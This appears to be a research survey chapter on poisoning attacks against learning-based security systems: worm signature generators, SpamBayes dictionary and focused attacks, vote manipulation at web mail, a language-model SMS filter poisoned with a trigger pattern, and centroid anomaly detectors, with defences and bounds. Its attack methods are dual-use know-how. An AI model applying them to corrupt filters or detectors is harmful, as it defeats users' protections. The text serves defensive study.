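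Newsome and colleagues found that another attack, which they call the correlated outlier attack, did defeat the Bayes learner. The attacker plants features that already occur together in a small share of ordinary traffic, and each copy of the worm includes only some of them.

Suppose 5% of ordinary messages contain all ten words in a certain set, and each copy of the worm contains three of them. The learner finds each word more often in the suspicious pool than in the innocuous one, so it treats all ten as signs of a worm. If each is worth 1 point, a copy of the worm scores 6 + 3 = 9, while an ordinary message with all ten words scores 10. Any threshold below 10 blocks 5% of ordinary messages, and any threshold above 9 misses every copy of the worm.

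No threshold avoids this choice, and collecting more samples does not help, because the new samples contain the same features. Newsome and colleagues expected few sites to accept many false positives, so most would let the worm through. Barreno and colleagues classify this as an availability attack because it can block legitimate traffic, but a defender who chooses to avoid false positives turns it into an integrity attack.

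The attacker has to guess how common features are in traffic he cannot see. If he picks features that are too rare, few ordinary messages are affected, and if he picks ones that are too common, the learner gives them little weight. The calculations in *Paragraph* suggest he has considerable room for error. The same reasoning applies to Bayesian spam filters, which also add up evidence from individual features, in their case words.

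The Polygraph paper suggested using innocuous traffic about a month old, so that an attacker could not slip a new worm's necessary content into the innocuous pool. This precaution does not stop the correlated outlier attack, because the planted features have nothing to do with the flaw the worm exploits. A patient attacker could add them to ordinary traffic before even finding a flaw.

### Mislabelled noise

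The attacks in *Paragraph* work even when every label is correct. *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* (Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues, 2006) studies a worm that instead relies on wrong labels. With each infection attempt, the worm sends a harmless fake message to the same address. Many flow classifiers judge traffic by its source or destination, so they put both messages in the suspicious pool.

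Polygraph's designers expected some innocent traffic to end up in the pool of suspicious samples. Their conjunction and token-subsequence learners started with each sample in its own group and repeatedly merged the two groups whose shared signature flagged the fewest innocent messages. In the 2005 tests, this kept the worm samples together even when 91% of the pool was innocent traffic. The Bayes learner, which did not group samples, tolerated up to 80%.

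Those tests used ordinary traffic as noise. In the attack, each fake shares some random content with the infection attempt it accompanies but lacks the worm's necessary content. This random content is rarer in ordinary traffic than the necessary content, so the learner tends to merge each worm sample with its own fake. The resulting signatures describe the random content and match no later copies of the worm. To mislead the Bayes learner, the fakes also carry pieces of strings that are moderately common in ordinary traffic, which creates the same dilemma as the correlated outlier attack.

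Polygraph's code was not public, so Perdisci and colleagues wrote their own version and ran the attack 65 times at each noise level, in two sets that used different planted strings. The table shows each set's success rates.

| Learner misled | One fake per worm sample (50% noise) | Two fakes per worm sample (67% noise) |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | 73% and 65% | 89% and 95% |
| Token subsequence | 60% and 40% | 73% and 90% |
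| Bayes | 100% and 90% | 100% and 100% |
| All three at once | 44% and 20% | 62% and 85% |

Deliberate noise was clearly more harmful than ordinary noise. But Polygraph's designers had recommended running all three learners and choosing the best signature, and at 50% noise, at least one learner produced a useful signature in more than half of the runs. A defender who followed this advice would therefore often have had some protection. Perdisci and colleagues suggested making the attack harder by not counting the same bytes towards several tokens, but they expected a modified attack to still work.

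Better labels are a more direct remedy. A fake message does not take over the server, so a classifier that monitors the running server can reject it. Newsome and colleagues considered this a solution to noise injection. Perdisci and colleagues were more doubtful, because the methods available in 2006 worked mainly for worms that attacked applications rather than the operating system itself. They proposed combining evidence from several sensors on machines and networks. Even perfect labels would not stop red herrings, because every message that carries them really is a worm.

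### Limits on learning from content

Since accurate labels are not enough, Newsome and colleagues called for learners with a proven limit on how many mistakes they make before reaching an accurate signature. They suggested studying Winnow, an existing algorithm with such a guarantee.

Two years later, Venkataraman, Blum and Song proved results in the opposite direction in *Limits of Learning-based Signature Generation with Adversaries*. These were lower bounds on the number of mistakes an attacker can force, however cleverly the learner uses its data. Valizadeh and van Dijk say the bounds cover, under common assumptions, any algorithm that learns by extracting patterns. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (2020) describes them more narrowly, as covering signature generators based on conjunctions of features that are either present or absent. The dropped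 red herring attack illustrates the idea for a simple conjunction learner, which has to see at least one more sample for every planted feature.

On either description, the bounds apply to learners that look for patterns in message content, not to a system that runs the vulnerable program and traces which parts of a message caused the takeover. Such a system can ignore a red herring because the planted bytes have no effect on the program. Barreno and colleagues similarly recommend that learning systems in general use features related to the intrusion itself. However, running and monitoring the vulnerable software is harder than copying traffic as it enters a network.

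Another possibility is to let the learner abstain from predicting. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that labels a stream of items. Some items are random draws from an ordinary source, and an attacker inserts the rest. All the labels are correct, as in *Paragraph*. Every wrong prediction counts against the learner, but an abstention counts only if the item came from the ordinary source.

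Their method scores how much uncertainty remains among the rules that fit the data so far. For each new item, the learner calculates what the score would be after each label. If both scores are high, it abstains. Otherwise it predicts the label with the higher score. A wrong prediction cuts the score by at least a quarter, and since the score can't fall below 1, the learner can make only a limited number of mistakes.

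If the learner knows what the ordinary source looks like, it makes at most

*d* × ln(1 + *T*) / ln(4/3)

mistakes over *T* items, and on average it abstains on no more than two ordinary items. Here *d* is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the set of possible rules is. With *d* = 10 and a million items, the limit is 480 mistakes.

A learner that does not know the ordinary source has to abstain more often to make fewer mistakes. Blanchard and colleagues prove that, against an attacker who fixes his insertions in advance, the learner can limit its mistakes to roughly √*T* while abstaining on roughly *d* × √*T* ordinary items. They also prove that no learner can do substantially better in general. With the same numbers and ignoring constants, the learner would make about 1,000 mistakes and abstain about 10,000 times.

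A worm filter could abstain by sending a doubtful message to a slower classifier that monitors a running server, so abstaining on ordinary traffic would only delay it. The learner might also use an innocuous pool to estimate roughly what ordinary traffic looks like. But the guarantee weakens as signatures become more flexible. If a signature can require any combination of 400 features, *d* is 400, and the limit for a million items rises to about 19,000 mistakes. In the simulated outbreak, 400 samples were enough for the worm to reach a third of the vulnerable machines.

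## A spam filter trained on the spammer's own messages

In 2002, three years before Polygraph, Graham's *A Plan for Spam* proposed filtering mail by combining the spam probabilities of its individual words. His own filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and blocked no wanted mail. Open-source programmers developed the idea into SpamBayes, which had more than 700,000 downloads by 2008.

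SpamBayes' *Frequently Asked Questions* advise users to train the filter on recent mail, which includes the spammers' latest messages.

### How SpamBayes scores a message

SpamBayes starts with messages already sorted into spam and "ham", the project's word for wanted mail. For each word it finds *b*, the share of spam messages that contain the word, and *g*, the share of ham messages that do. The raw score, as Robinson explains in *A Statistical Approach to the Spam Problem*, is

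*p* = *b* / (*b* + *g*)

A score near 1 suggests spam and a score near 0 suggests ham. A word that has appeared in one spam message and nowhere else would get a raw score of 1, which is far too confident. SpamBayes therefore blends the raw score with a neutral 0.5. If *n* training messages contain the word, its final score is

*f* = (0.45 × 0.5 + *n* × *p*) / (0.45 + *n*)

The single sighting then gives 0.84, and the neutral value matters less as sightings accumulate.

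When a new message arrives, SpamBayes picks out up to 150 words whose scores are furthest from 0.5, ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. It multiplies their scores together and computes *H*, the probability that random scores would give a product at least that small. A tiny *H* means the message contains too many ham-like words for chance to explain. It then repeats the calculation with 1 − *f* in place of *f*, which gives *S*, and a tiny *S* is evidence of spam. The message's score is

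*I* = (1 + *H* − *S*) / 2

By default, SpamBayes labels a message ham if its score is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" in between. If a friend forwards a spam message in order to discuss it, the email contains strong evidence for both spam and ham, so *H* and *S* are both close to 0 and the score is close to 0.5.

### How an ordinary word becomes suspicious

If the word "agenda" appears in 50 of an inbox's 5,000 ham messages (1%) and 5 of its 5,000 spam messages (0.1%), it scores 0.09 and counts as good evidence of ham.

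Now suppose 101 more spam messages arrive, all containing "agenda", and the user correctly marks them as spam. The word now appears in 106 of 5,101 spam messages, or 2.1%, and still in 1% of the ham. Its score rises to 0.67. A message with ten such words would have scored almost 0 before and now scores about 0.84, so SpamBayes moves it from ham to unsure.

Scores can change much faster if the training data are unbalanced. Peters (2003), in *Give up on experimental_ham_spam_imbalance_adjustment?*, describes a filter trained on 30,000 ham messages and 100 spam. The word "fudge" appears in 100 of the ham and none of the spam, so it scores 0.002. Training on one spam message that contains the word raises its score to 0.75. Peters, a SpamBayes developer, was discussing accidents of training, not attacks.

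### The dictionary attack

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) tested what happens when an attacker does this to many words at once. They imagined an organisation that retrains SpamBayes periodically, perhaps weekly, on everyone's mail. The attacker can write any message body but has little control over the headers, and the organisation always labels his messages as spam when it retrains the filter.

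In the indiscriminate version, called a dictionary attack, each decoy contains a huge list of words. The researchers tried an English dictionary of 98,568 words and a list of the 90,000 most common words in a collection of Usenet newsgroup posts, which include slang and misspellings that a dictionary lacks. They also simulated an ideal attack containing every possible word. They drew ordinary mail from a public research collection of 92,189 messages, based on emails from the energy company Enron with spam added.

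With a training set of 10,000 messages, half of them spam, 101 decoys made up 1% of the data. That many decoys using the Usenet list caused the filter to misclassify 36% of the ham. The group published a fuller breakdown in 2010, using inboxes of about 1,000 messages and the same 1% share of decoys.

| Training data | Ham labelled ham | Ham labelled unsure | Ham labelled spam | Spam labelled spam |
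|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 97% | 2.5% | 0% | 80% |
| English dictionary | 66% | 23% | 12% | 98% |
| Usenet words | 47% | 29% | 24% | 99% |
| Every possible word | 4.6% | 12% | 83% | 100% |

The poisoned filter catches more spam than the clean one, but it also blocks legitimate mail because it has learned to treat ordinary words as signs of spam.

A spammer can still benefit from this. Most people rarely open the spam folder, so they miss legitimate messages that the filter puts there. Once they realise this, they have to search the folder or switch the filter off, and either way they see the spam. Unsure labels cause similar trouble, because a user who must check every doubtful message saves little time. Nelson and colleagues judged from the error rates, without observing any users, that most users would gain nothing from the filter at the 1% level.

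The 1% figure also understates the size of the attack, because it counts messages and these messages are very long. When decoys were 2% of the messages, they contained between six and seven times as many words as all the genuine mail combined. In *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list, Mason (2008) suggested limiting the number of words the filter learns from any one message.

### Blocking one message

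An attacker who wants to stop a particular message needs far fewer words. In the researchers' example, a contractor wants to keep a customer from seeing a rival's bid. He sends the customer spam that mentions the rival's name, products and employees. The filter learns to associate those words with spam and may then block the bid. The rest of the customer's mail arrives normally, so the customer has no reason to switch the filter off.

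Nelson and colleagues tested this focused attack on 20 target ham messages, using an inbox of 5,000 messages. They sent 300 decoys, equal to 6% of the inbox (the paper gives 16%, an arithmetic slip). When the attacker could guess only 30% of a target's words, the filter's classification changed for 60% of the targets. Partial guesses work because the decoys greatly raise the spam scores of the guessed words, while the other words' scores fall only slightly as they become a little rarer among spam messages.

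Estimates of the attack's strength vary. In the 2008 paper, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time with 100 decoys and half the words guessed. Barreno (2008), in *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, averaged over 200 runs instead of 20 and found that decoys amounting to 2% of the inbox caused errors nearly every time. The 2010 figures are closer to Barreno's. The larger samples deserve more weight, but the estimates differ too much to treat any one percentage as exact.

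### Rejecting messages that do harm

Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI. Before a new message enters the training data, the defender measures what it would do to the filter:

1. Train a small filter on a sample of existing mail.
2. Train a second filter on the same sample plus the new message.
3. Test both on other messages whose labels are known.
4. Repeat with different samples, and reject the new message if it causes substantially more errors on average.

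In the first trial, each dictionary decoy reduced the number of correctly labelled ham messages in a 50-message test set by at least 6.8 on average. No ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. A cut-off between these two values caught every decoy and rejected nothing else.

In the larger trial in 2010, the defence also caught every dictionary decoy. With the decoys removed, the filter labelled 95% of ham correctly, compared with 47% under the Usenet attack. But even without an attack, the defence threw out about 3% of genuine training messages, and correctly labelled ham fell from 97% to 95%. Spam detection improved from 80% to 87%, perhaps because some genuine messages confuse the filter more than they help it. Training also took about a hundred times as long. The researchers warned that the defence might reject the first examples of a new kind of spam, which a learning filter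 needs.

RONI did much worse against the focused attack. A decoy aimed at one future message barely affects how the filter classifies the messages in the test set, so the defender sees nothing wrong. Even when the attacker knew every word of the target, the defence removed only a quarter of the decoys, and the filter still misclassified 79% of the targets. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, also found that rejecting samples by their individual impact stops indiscriminate poisoning but misses targeted samples that each do little harm.

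*Defending Against Adversarial Denial-of-Service Data Poisoning Attacks* (2021) says the method requires a lot of computation and is liable to overfit when there are few messages relative to the number of words. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) adds that the method uses samples inefficiently and that its designers did not specify how to choose them.

An ordinary Bayesian filter has a single statistical description of all spam, which the decoys distort. *A Mixture Model Based Defense for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2018) proposes a filter that keeps several descriptions, so a batch of strange messages need not alter the description of all the others.

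### Moving the thresholds

The other defence from 2008 leaves the decoys in the training data and changes the cut-offs between ham, unsure and spam. A dictionary attack raises the scores of nearly all messages, but if ham still scores lower than spam, new cut-offs might separate them again.

The defender trains the filter on half the data and uses it to score the other half. For each threshold, she counts the spam messages below it and the ham messages above it. She sets the lower threshold where spam makes up 5% of these misplaced messages, and the upper one where it makes up 95%. A variant uses 10% and 90%.

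This stopped the filter from labelling any wanted mail as spam at any strength of attack, and the filter labelled only a moderate amount of it unsure. But it also labelled almost all spam unsure, even when decoys were 1% of the data. Users would no longer lose wanted mail to the spam folder, but they would have to sort the spam themselves. The attack brought the scores of wanted mail and spam too close together for any thresholds to separate them well, probably because spam scores were already near the top of the scale and had little room to rise.

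### Did Bayesian poisoning exist?

Two years before these experiments, *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) reviewed the evidence that adding words to spam could harm statistical filters. Graham-Cumming, who worked on one such filter, POPFile, noted that companies selling other kinds of filter said poisoning worked, while people who made Bayesian filters said it did not.

Most of the studies he reviewed tested evasion, or getting spam past a filter. In his own earlier evasion test, adding random words got only 0.04% of messages past POPFile. SpamBayes ignores random letters because a word it has never seen scores exactly 0.5, which is inside the range of scores it leaves out (Peters, 2003, *Back to language issue*). Wittel and Wu did get spam past SpamBayes in 2004 by adding 50 common English words to each message, though critics objected that their test messages had unrealistically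 sparse headers.

Graham-Cumming then tried a form of real poisoning. He sent large numbers of spam messages, each containing one random eight-letter word, to a simple Bayesian filter that trained itself on every message it received. Each message added to the total amount of spam, so every genuine spam word seemed slightly rarer. It took 341,700 extra messages to reduce spam detection from 99.8% to just under 97%, which let 101 real spam messages through. The filter also made fewer mistakes with legitimate mail as a result. He concluded that poisoning was "real, but either impractical or defeatable".

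His test and the 2008 experiments gave the attacker different knowledge and measured different harms.

| | One-word messages (2006) | Dictionary attack (2008) | Focused attack (2008) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's knowledge of the user's mail | None | Its language | Some words of one future message |
| Extra messages | 341,700 | 101 | 300 |
| Harm measured | Spam delivered | Ham misclassified | Target message misclassified |
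| Result | 3% of spam | 36% of ham, with Usenet words | 60% of targets, with 30% of words guessed |

The two sets of results are compatible. An attacker can do little to get spam delivered without knowing something about the user's mail, but can make the filter block wanted mail if they know the user's language. Graham-Cumming's review included one study of wanted mail being blocked. In 2004 Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to the spam in a filter's training and test data. The share of blocked messages that were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. They suggested ignoring common words, and Graham-Cumming counted the attack among those with a known remedy. His review describes nothing like the focused attack, and the 2008 researchers had no good remedy for it.

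The disagreement matters most for retraining. Graham-Cumming recommended retraining regularly, citing a 2005 study by Lowd and Meek in which retraining defeated every attack they tried, even when the new training data contained the attackers' added words. But those attacks were meant to get spam delivered. Retraining stops them because the filter learns that the added words are signs of spam, and the dictionary attack exploits the same learning to block wanted mail.

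Neither author had evidence that spammers were deliberately poisoning filters. Mason, who had worked on the 2004 study, wrote in his 2008 post that he had not seen spammers use such attacks in the four years since. The 2008 figures cover one program at its default settings, and filters such as SpamAssassin already combined word scores with other tests. Researchers still cite the result, for example in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025), but it does not measure current mail services.

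### Filters that retrain on user reports

Nelson and colleagues assumed that the attacker's messages were always labelled as spam. They noted that an attacker who could get his messages labelled as ham might do more, because he could train the filter to deliver spam. Web mail services created that opportunity by letting users vote on whether a message was spam.

In *Spam or ham?*, Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011) studied four months of votes at a large web mail provider. Spammers were using bots to control hijacked accounts and vote "not spam" on incoming spam, which let their machines keep sending it for longer. The researchers detected this by clustering accounts, and identified 1.1 million that were potentially compromised, with a false positive rate of 0.17%. This is much stronger evidence of real attacks than anything in the dispute over Bayesian poisoning, although the attackers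 corrupted the labels on messages rather than their wording.

Attackers can also use public reports to block wanted messages. In *SpamDam*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained text-message filters on more than 76,000 spam texts that people had posted on Twitter and Weibo. When they added false reports with no particular target, keeping them below 5% of the data, the share of spam caught fell by at most 1.6%, and false positives hardly changed. The modern language model they used was far less sensitive to indiscriminate poisoning than SpamBayes had been.

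The filter was much more vulnerable to a targeted attack. The researchers planted a pattern in the reported spam so that the filter would block harmless texts that matched it, such as those from a well-known organisation. When they poisoned 1% of the spam messages, the attack worked up to 54% of the time, while overall accuracy fell by only 1.6%. An operator who watched only overall accuracy could easily miss the attack.

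Ignoring new reports would also let spam through. A similar model trained on a spam collection from 2012 caught 99% of the spam in that collection, but under 80% of the spam that people reported between 2018 and 2023.

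## How far an anomaly detector's average can be moved

Unlike a spam filter, an anomaly detector needs no labels, because it learns what ordinary data look like and flags anything too different. The simplest kind that keeps learning as it runs is one that stores the average of past data and flags anything more than a fixed distance from it. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) list uses of this method in intrusion detection, wireless sensor networks and the monitoring of jet engines. The method is also simple enough that they could prove how far an attacker can move the average.

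### The detector and its updates

The detector describes each item, such as a web request, by a list of numbers, which it treats as a point in space. If *c* is the average of the points it has learned from and *r* is the radius, it flags a new point *x* when

‖*x* − *c*‖ > *r*

where the bars stand for distance. The points it accepts therefore fill a ball around the average.

The detector includes the points it accepts in the average and discards the points it flags, so an attacker cannot move the average far with one extreme point. The radius stays fixed. Operators usually set it by hand after looking at the false alarms, and a radius that adjusted itself would give attackers a second thing to manipulate.

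With unlimited memory, the average covers every point the detector has ever accepted. If it already covers *n* points, a new point changes it to

*c* + (*x* − *c*) / (*n* + 1)

With limited memory, the detector always keeps *n* points, so each new one replaces an old one:

*c* + (*x* − *x*ₒₗₔ) / *n*

The detector might drop the oldest point, a random point or the one nearest to the new point. It can also subtract a point equal to the current average, which makes the new average *c* + (*x* − *c*) / *n*. This last rule, "average-out", is convenient because the detector needs to store only the average.

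Suppose a detector looks only at the length of web requests. Its average over ten past requests is 500 bytes and its radius is 100, so it accepts lengths from 400 to 600. If an honest request of 460 bytes arrives, the average falls to 496.4 with unlimited memory, or to 496 under the average-out rule. If a request of 650 bytes arrives instead, the detector flags it and the average stays at 500.

The detector will accept a 650-byte request once its average reaches 550. The table shows how the average rises from 500 if an attacker keeps sending the longest request the detector accepts, and nobody else sends anything.

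| Decoys accepted | Average with unlimited memory | Average with limited memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 509.1 | 510 |
| 2 | 517.4 | 520 |
| 3 | 525.1 | 530 |
| 5 | 538.9 | 550 |
| 7 | 551.1 | 570 |

With limited memory, five decoys are enough, and each moves the average by 10 bytes. With unlimited memory, seven are enough, and each moves the average less than the one before.

### Relative displacement

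To compare detectors with different scales, Kloft and Laskov divide the distance the average has moved towards the attacker's target by the radius. They call this the relative displacement, *D*. In the example, a move from 500 to 550 is a displacement of 0.5. When points have many dimensions, only movement in the target's direction counts.

An accepted point lies at most one radius from the average, and the average moves by only a fraction of that distance. With average-out, the fraction is 1/*n*, so no point can add more than 1/*n* to the displacement. The attacker gets the full amount by placing his decoy on the edge of the ball, directly between the average and his target. Anywhere else, part of the push is wasted. After *i* decoys, the displacement is therefore

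*D* = *i* / *n*

With unlimited memory, the first decoy adds 1/(*n* + 1), the second 1/(*n* + 2), and so on. The sum of these shrinking steps is at most

*D* = ln(1 + *i*/*n*)

so the attacker needs at least *n* × (*e*ᴰ − 1) decoys. Each further radius requires him to multiply the total number of points in the detector's memory by *e*, or about 2.7. Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner*, credit the first analysis of this detector to Nelson in 2005 and to Nelson and Joseph in 2006. Kloft and Laskov gave a new proof of the exponential result and added the linear one for limited memory.

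For a detector that starts with 1,000 honest points, the two formulas give these numbers of decoys:

| Displacement in radii | Limited memory | Unlimited memory (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 105 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 649 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,718 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 6,389 |
| 5 | 5,000 | 147,413 |

Unlimited memory gives strong protection against distant targets but almost none against a target just outside the ball. A smaller radius helps in either case, as Barreno and colleagues pointed out in 2006, because the same target is then more radii away. But it also causes more false positives.

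Barreno and colleagues also examined a detector that retrains on batches of data. One retraining can move the average by at most one radius, however many decoys the batch contains, because every decoy must fall inside the current ball. A huge first batch would also make the average harder to move later, since those points stay in memory and hold it back. If the detector starts with no honest data, moving it three radii takes at least 16 decoys over five retrainings, but may take only 10 over ten retrainings. Retraining less often therefore forces the attacker to use more decoys, but the detector adapts more slowly.

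### Why forgetting helps both sides

If a detector has unlimited memory, each new point has less weight in the average than the one before, whoever sent it. Suppose the typical length of a site's honest requests changes permanently from 500 to 550 bytes after a million requests. If the detector accepts all the new requests, its average takes another million to get halfway to 550. With a memory of 1,000 requests and the average-out rule, it gets halfway after about 690.

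The same difference helps an attacker, who would need almost 650,000 decoys to move the first detector's average by half a radius, but only 500 to move the second's. A real change and an attack both give the detector a series of acceptable points on one side of its average, and the update formula cannot distinguish between them. Kloft and Laskov consider the exponential guarantee of little practical use, because a detector that never forgets adapts too slowly.

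Choosing how much to remember is difficult even without an attacker, because an average of few points is noisy and an average of many may be out of date. *An Adaptive Method for Weak Supervision with Drifting Data* (2023) balances these two errors by trying longer and longer stretches of past data. It stops when adding older data changes the estimate by more than a threshold, which indicates that the data have drifted. Kloft and Laskov simply advise a larger *n*, which makes each decoy proportionally less effective but slows adaptation.

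Another way to discard old points is to have each new point replace its nearest neighbour. Because the two are similar, the average should hardly move. In simulations with a memory of 100 points and 500 decoys, this rule slowed the attacker when the points had only two dimensions. But his progress was still linear, and it became faster as the number of dimensions grew. With 100 dimensions, the rule was even less secure than average-out.

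In a space with many dimensions, replacing the nearest neighbour can move the average almost as much as replacing a typical point, because even the nearest neighbour is usually far away. Kloft and Laskov give a rough estimate in which each of the *n* stored points occupies a small ball inside one large ball. The radius of each small ball is then about (1/*n*)^(1/*d*) times the large radius, where *d* is the number of dimensions. For 100 points, this ratio is 0.1 in two dimensions and 0.95 in a hundred.

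### An attacker with a limited share of the traffic

The analysis so far assumes that the attacker sends every new point. On a working network, other people's traffic keeps arriving and pulls the average back. Kloft and Laskov model this by letting each new point come from the attacker with probability *ν*, and otherwise from legitimate traffic centred on the detector's original average.

At a displacement of *D*, each decoy pushes the average forward by 1/*n*, and each honest point pulls it back by *D*/*n* on average. The pull grows as the average moves away from its starting point, until the two forces balance. That happens when *ν* = (1 − *ν*) × *D*, so the expected displacement can never exceed

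*ν* / (1 − *ν*)

An attacker who controls 10% of the traffic can therefore move the average by at most 0.11 radii, or 11 bytes in the request-length example. With 20% he can move it by up to 0.25 radii, and with half the traffic by up to a full radius. He would need a third of the traffic to get the 650-byte request accepted.

This is a stronger guarantee than the exponential one, because an attacker whose target lies beyond the limit fails no matter how long he continues. The limit does not depend on *n*, although a longer memory would slow the average's approach to it. With a memory of 1,000 points, an attacker who supplies 10% of the traffic moves the average by 0.066 radii after 1,000 requests and by 0.110 after 5,000.

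The limit applies to the expected displacement, so a lucky run of decoys could briefly push the average past it. The paper proves that these fluctuations vanish as the memory grows. A very short memory lets the attacker reach the limit sooner and possibly exceed it by chance.

### Stopping when false positives rise

The calculation assumes that the detector accepts every honest point. But as the ball moves, some honest points fall outside it. The detector flags these points and does not learn from them, so they no longer help hold the average in place. The attacker could then move it faster.

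Kloft and Laskov's remedy is to set a limit, *α*, on the share of honest points that the detector flags. If false positives exceed the limit, the defender restores a safe earlier version of the detector and temporarily stops it learning. They prove that under this rule the expected displacement stays below

(*ν* + *α*(1 − *ν*)) / ((1 − *ν*)(1 − *α*))

An attacker with 10% of the traffic can move the average by at most 0.117 radii when the false-positive limit is 0.5%, slightly more than the 0.111 in the simpler model. With a limit of 5%, the maximum is 0.170. If *α* is 0, the formula reduces to *ν* / (1 − *ν*), so even the strictest limit does not lower the original bound. The limit is meant to keep that bound approximately true when the detector can reject honest points.

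The defender needs to measure false positives before the damage is done, so Kloft and Laskov suggest storing new data for a while, perhaps 24 hours, and estimating the false-positive rate before the detector learns from them. If the limit on that rate is too low, the detector will hardly ever learn, and if it is too high, an attack may go unnoticed.

The most questionable assumption is that honest traffic stays centred on the same point. A real change in that traffic also pushes honest points out of the ball and raises false positives. The rule would then stop the detector from learning when learning is most needed. An operator would have to inspect the flagged traffic to tell whether an attack or an ordinary change caused the alarm.

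### Tests on web traffic

Kloft and Laskov tested their results on requests they recorded over ten days at Fraunhofer FIRST, a German research institute. They drew a random sample of 2,950 from 145,069 requests. They used 69 examples of 20 real exploits as the attacks. Exploits are inputs that make a vulnerable program run an attacker's code. The detector represented each request by the three-byte sequences it contained. Each of the nearly 17 million possible sequences is a dimension, but about 250 combinations of these dimensions captured 99% of the variation.

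In the first test, the attacker supplied all the new data. The detector stored 250 requests, and its radius accepted 99.9% of its training requests. Each new request replaced the stored request nearest to it. The attacker got every exploit accepted after replacing between 2% and 35% of the stored requests (roughly 5 to 88). The attacker's progress was linear, as predicted, but about half as fast as the average-out formula gives. The attacker has to send real requests, and often no real request matches the ideal decoy.

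For the other tests, Kloft and Laskov calculated the share of traffic an attacker would need for each exploit in the journal version of the paper (2012). The exploits lay 0.058 to 0.179 radii outside the ball and would require shares of 5.5% to 15.2%. Fifteen of the twenty would require more than 13%.

They checked the two extreme cases by simulation, using the average-out rule.

| Exploit | Predicted share needed | Largest share that failed | Smallest share that succeeded |
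|---|---|---|---|
| Closest to the ball | 5.5% | 4.5% | 6% |
| Farthest from the ball | 15.2% | 14% | 16% |

The predictions were accurate. In a separate experiment, the researchers concluded that a false-positive limit of 0.5% was high enough not to interrupt normal operation. The predictions in the table ignore false positives, but a limit that low would hardly change them.

At these distances, the exponential guarantee would have helped little. To get the farthest exploit past a detector with 1,000 initial points, an attacker would have needed about 196 decoys if the detector had unlimited memory and 179 if it used average-out. The two formulas give nearly the same number because the exploits were so close to ordinary requests.

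Kloft and Laskov argue that controlling 5% or more of the traffic would be extremely expensive on a highly visible site. That is plausible for a site with millions of visitors, but the institute's server received only about 14,500 requests a day, so even a 15% share would have taken only a few thousand extra requests. A small organisation that relied on this limit would also need to stop one sender from supplying a large part of its traffic.

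The evidence comes from one server, one set of exploits and an attacker that the researchers programmed. The agreement between theory and simulation strongly supports the mathematics, because the simulations followed the model closely, but it is weaker support for using the same percentages on another network, where exploits may be closer to or farther from ordinary traffic.

### If the attacker knows less

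All these results assume that the attacker knows the algorithm, the data and the exact position of the average at every moment. Kloft and Laskov justify this assumption by Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if its opponents know how it works. They add that someone who can watch traffic to the protected application sees roughly the data the detector receives.

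A limit on what a fully informed attacker can achieve also holds for one who knows less, so a defender can rely on the bounds for traffic share without keeping anything secret. The linear formula for an attacker who sends all the data describes the best he can do. He would do worse if he misjudged the position of the average, because he would waste some decoys outside the ball and place others too far inside it.

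*Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019) provides some evidence of how much an attacker's knowledge of the system matters. It studies face recognition systems that store several samples of a user's face and add new ones after successful logins, to keep up with changes such as ageing or a new beard. An impostor tries to get a series of intermediate samples accepted until the system also accepts his own face. He has one photograph of the user but does not know the stored samples. He succeeded in over 70% of cases with fewer than ten attempts when he knew the neural network the system used, and in about 15% when he had to use a different network as a substitute.

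### More complex detectors

Kernels are a standard way to make the detector more flexible when a ball is too simple a shape for real traffic. A kernel is a function that compares two items as though they were points in another space, usually one with many more dimensions. A ball in that space can correspond to a complicated region in the original data. Kloft and Laskov's proofs also apply there because they use only operations that kernels support.

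The ideal decoy in the new space may not correspond to any real item, so the proofs may overestimate what the attacker can do, which is the safer error. The bound with a false-positive limit also assumes that honest data are symmetric around the average in the attacker's direction, and some kernels break that symmetry. Kloft and Laskov report that the bounds remained accurate in practice, but their attack experiments used the simple linear version of the detector, so those experiments are weak evidence about more complicated kernels.

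Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) looked for similar guarantees that don't depend on this detector. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, they studied an attacker who watches a learner and adapts each poisoned point to its current state. As in Kloft and Laskov's model, each new point comes from the attacker with a fixed probability. They compute a certificate, a proven upper limit on the harm any such attacker can do on average in the long run. They then choose the learner's settings to minimize the sum of its expected error without an attack and a multiple of the certified harm. A larger multiple makes the learner more robust but usually less accurate on honest data.

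Bose and colleagues give workable certificates for learners that estimate an average and for linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a flat boundary. Their framework covers other learners in principle, but they leave the necessary calculations to future work. The idea of a fixed limit on an attacker who controls a fixed share of the data therefore extends beyond the centroid detector. The formula *ν* / (1 − *ν*) does not carry over, because it depends on honest points pulling the average back more strongly the further it moves, and neural networks have no comparably simple effect.

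A defender can also replace the plain average. *Online Robust Mean Estimation* (2023) gives each data provider a weight and, over many rounds, lowers it for providers whose accumulated data look like outliers. With a suitable threshold, each round of filtering removes more weight from malicious data than from honest data. This works only if the defender can track the same providers over time, which is harder on a public website, where an attacker may be able to use new addresses.

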